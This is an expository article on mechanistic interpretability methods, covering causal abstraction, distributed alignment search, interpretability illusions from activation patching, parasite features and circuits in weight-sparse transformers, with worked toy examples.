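Researchers can test whether a network uses a suspected algorithm by checking whether it responds to interchange interventions as the algorithm would. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory behind this procedure as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The result depends on the alignment map, and a flexible enough map can make even a network with random weights pass the test.

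### When an algorithm abstracts a network

Call the network $L$ and the algorithm $H$. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables to some part of the network, with a function that translates the activations there into a value of the variable. Together these functions form a map $\tau$. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every permitted intervention $i$,

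$$\tau(L_i(x)) = H_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x)).$$

The researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result (left), or translate the input and the intervention and then run the algorithm (right). Both must give the same values.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how the choice of map affects the result. The network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons are

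$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

One possible alignment is that $h_1$ stores p and $h_2$ stores q. We can test this by running the network on (false, true) and replacing $h_1$ with its value on (true, true). In the algorithm, p becomes true and the answer changes to "true". In the network, $h_1$ rises from −0.34 to 0.60, which brings the sum to only 1.54, and the answer stays "false". The alignment is therefore wrong, even though the network never makes a mistake on the task.

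The hidden vector is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates it back, the first coordinate equals p and the second equals q. She can then swap the first coordinate and rotate the vector forward again. The sum is now 1.88 and the network outputs "true". Its output also matches the algorithm's for every other swap of this kind.

### Learning the rotation

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so *distributed alignment search* (DAS), introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, learns it. Their main test was the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, the answer is "true" for two circles followed by two squares, and also for a circle and a star followed by a square and a triangle.

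The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ records whether the first two objects match, $B_2$ records whether the last two match, and the output is "true" if $B_1 = B_2$. To look for $B_1$ in a hidden layer, DAS repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the layer's activations from both runs.
2. Multiply both activation vectors by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which can only rotate or reflect them. Copy the coordinates set aside for $B_1$ from the source vector into the base vector.
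3. Multiply the result by $R^{-1}$, put it back into the base run and let the later layers finish.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If the base input is two circles and two squares, both variables are true. If the source input begins with a circle and a star, its $B_1$ is false. Swapping that value into the base run leaves one variable true and one false, so the algorithm outputs "false", and the network should too. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network that solved the task perfectly, and DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100 per cent.

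They also scored 100 per cent on a language model that judged whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. Here the algorithm's variable recorded whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". The aligned coordinates split into a representation of each word, so they held the two words rather than the relation between them. The coordinates in the equality network did not split. A network that had computed the relation therefore received the same score as one that had only stored what it needed to compute it.

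### Why any algorithm can fit

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the map for each layer can be any function that has an inverse. They proved that some such map makes any algorithm for a task a perfect abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

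- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation vector makes the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
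- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also cite evidence that the third assumption rarely fails in practice, although it can fail in language models with large vocabularies.

The proof constructs the map in two stages. The first stage re-encodes every activation vector the network can produce so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole vector and therefore the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs to label.

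The second stage deals with swaps, which combine a coordinate from the source run with coordinates from the base run. Most such combinations never occur in an ordinary run, so the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't constrain which activation vector the inverse map assigns to them. The coordinates identify both inputs, so they determine the algorithm's answer after the swap. The map can therefore send the combination to an unused vector that makes the network give that answer. An unused vector is always available, because uncountably many vectors lead to each answer and the construction needs only countably many.

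In the equality example, the algorithm outputs "false" after the swap, so the map returns a vector that makes the network output "false". The network does not have to compare the two pairs, because the map acts as a lookup table for the algorithm's outputs and the network only turns the returned vector into an output.

### Fitting maps to untrained networks

A proof that such a map exists does not show that it can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: one using individual neurons, one using rotations as in DAS, and one that was an invertible neural network.

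The network trained on the equality task had three layers and was more than 99 per cent accurate. With rotations, the IIA of the two-variable algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. With the non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so evidence about where the network stores a variable can depend on the map. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

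The second experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave to") or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with models of every size. With random weights, all the models scored 100 per cent. After training, the two smallest scored lower. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training confined their activations to fewer directions, making it harder for the map to extract information about the input.

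They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Near-perfect throughout, even before training |
| Non-linear, four layers | High, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Becomes perfect as training continues |
| Linear | Follows the model's accuracy and is nearly perfect only at the end |

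The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the high scores for models that cannot. If nothing is swapped, the map and its inverse cancel out and the model gives its usual answer, right or wrong. A swap lets the map supply the right answer instead.

The learned maps also had limits. Sutter and colleagues tried another algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object and leaves all comparisons to a later step. No map raised this algorithm's IIA much above 50 per cent. They think their non-linear map was too small, because further tests suggested that the layer still contained information about the first object. On the indirect-object task, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the names were absent from the training data.

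Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss an algorithm that the network uses, while unrestricted maps will find algorithms that it does not use, and there is no principled rule for how complex a map may be. Researchers had the same difficulty with probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a quantity that the network never uses. They proposed several ways to penalise or control for a probe's complexity, but never agreed on one.

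With linear maps, the score rises as the model learns, as would be expected if the test worked. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to interpret the results this way but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

### A valid abstraction that names the wrong cause

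An abstraction can be misleading even when the map is very simple. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes a network with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The network copies $X_1$ to $X_3$ and then to the output $X_5$, while $X_2$ has no effect on the output. The only inputs under consideration are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

In the proposed explanation, $Y_1$ determines $Y_2$, which determines $Y_3$. This would be correct if $Y_1$ stood for $X_1$. The post instead matches $Y_1$ with the irrelevant input $X_2$, $Y_2$ with $X_3$, and $Y_3$ with $X_5$.

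| Test | Network ($X_2, X_3, X_5$) | Explanation ($Y_1, Y_2, Y_3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Input (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Input (0, 0), middle variable set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Input (1, 1), middle variable set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Input (1, 0) | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The explanation passes every test on the original inputs, including the interventions, so it counts as a valid abstraction, but it fails whenever the two inputs differ.

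The post uses this example to distinguish *extensional* properties, which concern a system's outputs, from *intensional* properties, which concern how the system produces them. Two programs that sort a list by different methods have the same extension but different intensions. The post argues that interpretability aims to discover intensional properties and use them to predict extensional ones. For example, someone who learns that a network adds its inputs can predict its answer to a sum that nobody has tried.

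One commenter replied that the explanation should include the condition $X_1 = X_2$. Networks often learn rules that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, and researchers want to be able to describe those rules. The post's author answered that the condition would make the explanation's predictions correct but would not make it a good explanation of the mechanism. That seems right, because the output comes from $X_1$ even when the inputs match.

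An experimenter could expose the error by changing $X_1$ and leaving $X_2$ alone, much as Wang and colleagues separated names from positions in GPT-2's S-inhibition heads. But the definition in the post tests only interventions on the middle variable. The puzzle is therefore a good argument for varying the inputs more widely, but a weaker one against causal tests in general. Even with more varied inputs, a researcher has to suspect that two variables are confounded before she can separate them.

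### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the framework in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, any algorithm that abstracts it under some invertible map, but they deny that this is enough for a good explanation.

The theorem bears on an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple definitions of computation are trivial, because one can match the states of almost any physical object to the steps of almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program. The theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if researchers may define the parts however they like.

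Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the minimal sense with a second circuit for the equality task. $D_1$ records whether the first two objects match, $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four objects at once, and the output copies $D_2$. No part of this circuit records whether the last two objects match, but $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree exactly when those objects match, so a map that replaces $D_2$ with "$D_1$ agrees with $D_2$" recovers $B_2$. The circuit implements the two-variable algorithm under that map, although changing $B_1$ alone is awkward because the experimenter has to fix $D_1$ and also rewire $D_2$ to depend only on the last two objects.

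Many people would say the circuit does not really use that algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this intuition to the belief that a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she compares each pair separately, she should be able to solve the task with shapes and arrows too. A child whose mind worked like the second circuit might have to learn the new version from scratch.

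They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues as evidence that abstractions can support such predictions. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate variables that helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that the maps in the theorem are hard to find in practice, and report that reversible neural networks could not learn them. This holds for the algorithm that copies the first object, but Sutter and colleagues' maps reached near-perfect scores with other algorithms. The difficulty of learning these maps therefore gives little protection against a false match.

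### Are the restrictions justified?

One reason to prefer linear maps, independent of the theorem, is that later parts of a network read its activations mainly by multiplying them by matrices, so they can easily use information that lies along fixed directions. This makes linear storage likely but not necessary. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found small recurrent networks that store a sequence in layers, encoding each symbol's identity by direction and its position by magnitude. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but this is weak evidence because most searches have used linear maps.

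Language models represent numbers and weekdays on circles. Each circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can separate that plane from the other directions. The circles are therefore consistent with linear storage, although Sutter and colleagues list them as evidence of non-linear storage.

A less convincing reason to prefer linear maps is that they give untrained networks low scores. Calibrating a test on untrained networks is sensible, but the test then needs checking on other networks whose algorithms are known. Linear maps can also mislead in their own ways, and restricting the maps does not solve the forum post's puzzle, where every variable corresponds to a single node.

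The requirement that an alignment must work on new inputs has the best independent support, because anyone who fits a flexible model to data should test it on other data, whatever the model is for. The requirement also addresses both objections, since a lookup table has no entries for new names and the puzzle's explanation fails on the input (1, 0). It is harder to decide which inputs count as new, because Sutter and colleagues' maps passed with new sentences but failed with new names. When a map fails on new names, it may have memorised the training names, or the network may handle the new ones differently.

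Passing is not conclusive either, because a large map trained on enough names might learn the rule itself and apply it to the activations of a random network. Researchers can check for this by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network and counting only the difference between the two results as evidence about the trained network. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues (2024) adapted a related control from research on probes.

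Treating causal abstraction as a minimal condition is consistent, but it leaves "implements" with little content. If a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, we learn nothing new from finding that it implements one of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a useful explanation needs parts that are "native to how the system works". This requirement is right, but the researcher hoped the alignment would find those parts. She needs other evidence about them, for example from the weights or how the network learned, and Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that studying the learning process is essential.

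They also point out that the most accurate abstraction may not be the best explanation. Suppose a network follows the two-variable algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. A second algorithm with that exception built in would fit perfectly and have a higher IIA. But under the second algorithm, the network has made no mistake. To say that the network misjudged the pair, a researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its lower score.

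## Directions that change the output without being used

Restricting an alignment map to rotations and testing it on new inputs prevents many false matches, but not all. Patching one direction in a network's activations can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't use that direction for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can give a direction an influence on the output that it doesn't normally have.

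### Two idle directions that work together

To patch along a direction, an experimenter changes only how far the activation vector points that way. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1, $h$ the activation in the run she is changing and $h'$ the activation in the run she is copying from. Then

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v.$$

The patch can have the predicted effect only if the two inputs' activations differ along $v$ and changing the activation along $v$ affects the output. Makelov and colleagues noticed that $v$ can get these two properties from unrelated directions.

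Their example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The value $h_1$ is *causally disconnected*, because it varies with the input but the output doesn't depend on it. The value $h_2$ is *dormant*, because it is 0 in every ordinary run but changing it would change the output. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

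Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from a run on 5.

| What we patch | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, $v = (1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2,\ 0)$. The reading along $v$ is $5/\sqrt2$ in one run and $1/\sqrt2$ in the other, so the patch adds $4/\sqrt2$ times $v$, which is $(2, 2, 0)$. The difference between the readings comes entirely from $h_1$, but the patch also moves $h_2$ from 0 to 2, and $h_2$ has a weight of 2 in the output. The output is therefore 5, the same as when we patch $h_3$.

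Patching the direction at right angles to $v$, $(1/\sqrt2,\ -1/\sqrt2,\ 0)$, lowers the output by 4. We could therefore also say that $h_1$ and $h_2$ contain two active directions whose effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, so they need other evidence to argue against it.

### An MLP outside the circuit

Real networks have many disconnected directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and a weight matrix converts their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix's *null space*, the set of vectors it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changes in neuron activity within the null space don't affect the layer's output.

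Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect-object circuit. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, which receive a position signal from those heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little. Makelov's team used DAS to find one direction in the MLP that seemed to carry the signal. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream just after the MLP.

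Each patch used two sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. The table gives the average percentage fall in the logit difference and the share of patches that flipped the answer. A fall of 100 per cent would give the two names equal logits.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
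| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: the whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP results follow the pattern of the toy network. Patching one direction has a sizeable effect, but most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching every neuron at once does not weaken the model's preference for the right name. Overfitting does not explain this, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

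The residual-stream direction is the paper's example of a success. No part of the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so the paper counts the part that the name movers' queries ignore as disconnected. Removing that part from the learned direction made little difference to its effect. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction. The evidence therefore covers where the signal comes from and what reads it, as well as the effect of changing it.

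### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, when it completed sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". For each pair of facts, they fitted a direction in an MLP so that patching along it would change the model's answer, for example to "Rome" when they patched from a sentence about the Colosseum. The patch often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part, and patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

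The result helps to explain a puzzle about editing facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) had developed a method called ROME, which replaces a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output weights:

$$W' = W + ab^\top.$$

This is a *rank-one* edit, because the added matrix is the product of two vectors. Meng and colleagues used patching to choose which layers to edit, assuming that patching shows where the model stores a fact. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits also work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

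On an activation $x$, the edit adds $(b\cdot x)\,a$ to the MLP's output, while a patch along $v$ adds $(v\cdot x' - v\cdot x)\,Wv$. Both add a fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on $x$ only through one dot product. Makelov's team found that a slightly more general intervention than a patch, in which $v$ can have any length, closely approximated ROME in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the intervention's null-space part, its score for installing the new fact fell below 0.001 out of a maximum of 1. Conversely, they showed that every patch of this kind has a matching rank-one edit that changes the MLP's output identically at the patched word.

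An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new route through an MLP that has nothing to do with the original fact. Makelov and colleagues do not consider this a fault in the edit, because editing is meant to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Wu and Geiger helped develop DAS, and Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the paper they criticise (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

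Their main argument is that using the null space is normal. The directions in which a layer's activations vary across inputs need not avoid the null space of the next set of weights. A network's real representation of a variable will therefore usually include a part that those weights map to zero. Patching a whole component copies that part too, and researchers don't object to it. On this view, Makelov and colleagues discovered a fact about the geometry of activations that interpretability methods should be able to find.

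Wu and colleagues support this by applying the null-space test to $h_3$, the value that really carries the input in the toy network. They split its direction into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction appears to lose 80 per cent of its effect.

This figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the loss and gives an output of 5, whereas Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would increase the loss. The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output of this small network depends on only one direction. The objection to the test therefore still holds, since the test cannot distinguish the two directions here.

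Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. GPT-2 small gets 91.6 per cent of the indirect-object sentences right, and the patch flips only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they see as a null result. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The actual fall was much larger in absolute terms. The average logit difference was about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7 per cent is roughly 1.6, which changes the odds between the names about fivefold. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect of this size could flip the answer.

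The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so the search could succeed by finding a direction that returns the second fact's answer. Wu and colleagues would expect such a direction to fail on other facts. The experiment still shows that a patch can install an answer in an MLP, but it gives little evidence of what DAS would find with a larger and more varied set of facts.

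The two sides disagree more about how to describe the indirect-object results than about the results themselves. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions, while the residual stream carries a good deal. But they object to dismissing a direction that controls the output merely because the control runs through a null space, whereas Makelov and colleagues object to saying that the MLP passes on the signal in ordinary runs. Both objections can be right, since the first concerns what the network would do under an intervention and the second how it normally produces its answer.

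The MLP could still contain two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely because their argument predicts such a pair in almost every MLP that lies between two communicating components, whatever the MLP's weights. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation. They also assume that heads and MLPs are natural boundaries. In the toy network, rotating the hidden values can make the misleading direction take the role of $h_3$, but a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

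### When gender seems to control a verb

Misleading directions do not require a null space. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a more general kind, which can join two concepts that have nothing to do with each other. (Sutter also led the earlier work on non-linear maps.)

Their example is a rule that uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, so "The man next to the counter" would take "is" and "The woman next to the counter" would take "are". No competent model of English should follow this rule. Suppose we add a neuron to a language model that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet patching along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number can make the subject's gender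 appear to control the verb.

A real model needs no extra neuron, because it often has a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects already. Sutter and colleagues define the two ingredients as follows:

- A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by some property. Every input with the property gives a reading above a positive threshold $\delta$, and every input without it gives a reading below $-\delta$.
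- A *steering direction* controls some feature of the output. The model produces one behaviour whenever the reading is above a threshold and the opposite behaviour whenever it is below minus that threshold.

A *parasite feature* uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction when the two are causally independent in the model. How it does this is easiest to see from the formula for patching one coordinate of a linear alignment map:

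$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big[r\cdot(h' - h)\big]\,w.$$

The map reads along $r$ and writes along $w$. If it is a rotation, $r$ and $w$ must be the same unit vector, which gives the ordinary directional patch. A general invertible linear map only requires $r\cdot w = 1$, so it can read gender and write a large change in grammatical number.

For example, suppose "man" is represented by (−1, −1) and "woman" by (1, −1). The first number represents gender, and a positive second number produces a plural verb. Let $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The readings along $r$ differ by 2, so patching "woman" into "man" adds $2w$ and gives (1, 1), which makes the verb plural. Patching "man" into "woman" gives (−1, −3), and the verb stays singular. Patching one masculine subject into another changes nothing, because their gender readings are the same.

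Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists when the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the discriminative direction and vary little within each group. The map can then magnify the difference between groups enough to change the output, while differences within each group stay too small to change it. A similar theorem covers rotations, which need a larger separation because they cannot magnify differences.

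The proof relies on an unstated requirement that the model already follows the proposed rule. When both inputs belong to the same group, the patch leaves the output unchanged, and that output matches the rule only if the model was already following it. A model that adds correctly meets this requirement, but a model that writes "the woman is" does not follow the gender rule. In the agreement experiment, Sutter's team therefore trained the map to shift the verb when the subjects' genders differed and to leave its odds unchanged when they matched.

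Sutter and colleagues describe the 2023 construction as a special case of a parasite feature. It used a direction that no later part of the network uses, whereas a parasite feature can use one that the model uses for another purpose. For instance, a model may need the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction can also be active in normal use rather than dormant, as the number direction is whenever the model chooses between "is" and "are". A patched activation may therefore resemble one that an ordinary sentence would produce, so checking for unnatural activations may not expose the problem.

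### Agreement, addition and sentiment

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to search for parasite features. Each map rotated the activations and applied a linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates, and the researchers then patched one of those two. They patched the residual stream in all the experiments.

For the gender rule, the maps were trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new pairs. In Pythia-1B, the more flexible maps worked across many layers, and best in layer 4, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, patching at the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with the more flexible map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the odds rose by a factor of about 12 with the more flexible map and 13 with a rotation, so a rotation was enough to make gender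 appear to control the verb's number.

The addition experiment is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. When people add 27 and 64 by hand, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. The hypothesis, which comes from a published benchmark for interpretability methods, is that a model might represent this carry as a yes-or-no variable. If it does, changing the variable from yes to no should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B is over 99 per cent accurate on such sums, but rotations had failed to find the variable. The more flexible maps appeared to find it, and did best in layer 20.

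To interpret these maps, Sutter and colleagues moved the activations of randomly chosen prompts to points throughout the plane formed by the two transformed coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the other. The results for the gender rule were similar. By contrast, when they trained a map on ordinary number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

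They then deleted the whole plane from Llama's activations during ordinary addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas deleting random planes left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Llama therefore hardly needs this plane to add, although Sutter and colleagues point out that other components might have compensated for the loss.

They also trained maps that used the carry to change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. These links make no arithmetical sense, but each map worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Since the maps could evidently attach the carry to almost any change in the answer, their success with 10 is not evidence that Llama carries. The success of the other maps is not evidence that the link with 10 is spurious either, because a model with a real carry variable might also allow those links. The evidence that it is spurious has to come from the geometry and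 the deletion experiment.

In another test, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the subject's topic control the judgment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On sentences made from new nouns and adjectives, patching between topics raised the probability of the intended judgment relative to the other about 37-fold. A parasite feature can therefore pass a test on words not used to fit it.

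### Checking whether the model uses a direction

Sutter and colleagues conclude that responding to interventions as the algorithm predicts is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful. Their argument relies on two directions being causally independent, a term they do not define formally. They suggest that two directions should usually count as independent if they concern unrelated features of the training data, or if moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output. They do not claim that either condition is necessary.

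The gender feature is a clear case of a parasite, because English grammar does not connect gender and verb number. It is less clear that the carry feature is one, because in ordinary arithmetic the carry helps determine the tens digit. Sutter and colleagues also acknowledge that Llama may represent a real carry non-linearly, in which case their maps found a false version of a feature the model does have.

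The safeguards proposed in 2023 catch only some of these features. Makelov and colleagues recommended searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, but the parasite features were found there. Patching the whole MLP exposed the misleading direction inside it, because the full patch had no effect. The same test fails in the residual stream, because patching the whole stream transfers the answer whether or not the direction is misleading.

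Deleting the direction in ordinary runs is more informative, provided the model can perform the task and researchers account for self-repair. They can also map the surrounding plane, as Sutter's team did, to see whether ordinary inputs already lie where the proposed variable would put them. An easy control is to fit the same kind of map to a link that the model should not have, such as one between the carry and a change of 3. If this implausible link scores as well as the plausible one, the score is not evidence for either. Fitting maps to an untrained network would not reveal this problem, because such a network may lack the steering directions that training creates.

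The most direct check is to trace which components write to the direction and which read from it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the position signal in GPT-2. If the components that set a verb's number never read the subject's gender, a patch that makes gender control that number adds a connection the model does not have.

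## Circuits taken from pruned or replaced models

A patch adds a connection for the length of one experiment, but some methods alter the network far more before researchers draw a circuit. Pruning deletes every part that a task doesn't seem to need, and replacement swaps whole layers for simpler ones trained to imitate them. The resulting circuits are small and readable, but they describe the altered network, so researchers still have to show that the original works in the same way.

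### Transformers with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix. They gradually kept fewer entries as training went on, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

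Each neuron in a weight-sparse model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages spreading a concept over many coordinates. These coordinates are arbitrary in an ordinary transformer, but rotating them in a sparse one would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so sparsity gives individual coordinates a meaning. The nodes of the circuits are therefore single neurons and coordinates, and the edges are single weights.

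To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + k \times (\text{number of nodes kept}).$$

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compares circuits from sparse and dense models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. It switches off a node by freezing it at its average value over the training data, and it requires the finished circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Circuits from the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well.

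One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuits' nodes from the model, performance on the tasks collapsed.

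Their best evidence comes from another circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high. Suppose a flat list has one open bracket in 20 tokens, an average of 0.05, and a nested list has two, an average of 0.1. A nested list of 80 tokens would average 0.025 and look flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found it in the unpruned model, as well as in dense models of similar ability. The prediction concerned the whole model on inputs longer than those used for pruning, so its success supports the explanation in a way that a small circuit with a low loss does not.

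Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. To explain existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This result, which they call preliminary, shows that the translated direction controls the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model normally uses that direction.

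### A circuit for a rule the model never learned

Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by a stricter standard called *causal scrubbing*. Under that standard, a researcher must be able to swap any two values of a node that she claims are equivalent, and to give any node she calls irrelevant its value from arbitrary training text, without harming performance. Gao and colleagues use an easier test, in which they freeze irrelevant nodes at their averages. They defend it by arguing that an unnatural combination of activations should harm performance much more often than it helps.

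Pruning selects which nodes to delete based on the result, so it can find the rare combinations that help. This defence would be good if researchers chose the nodes without looking at the result.

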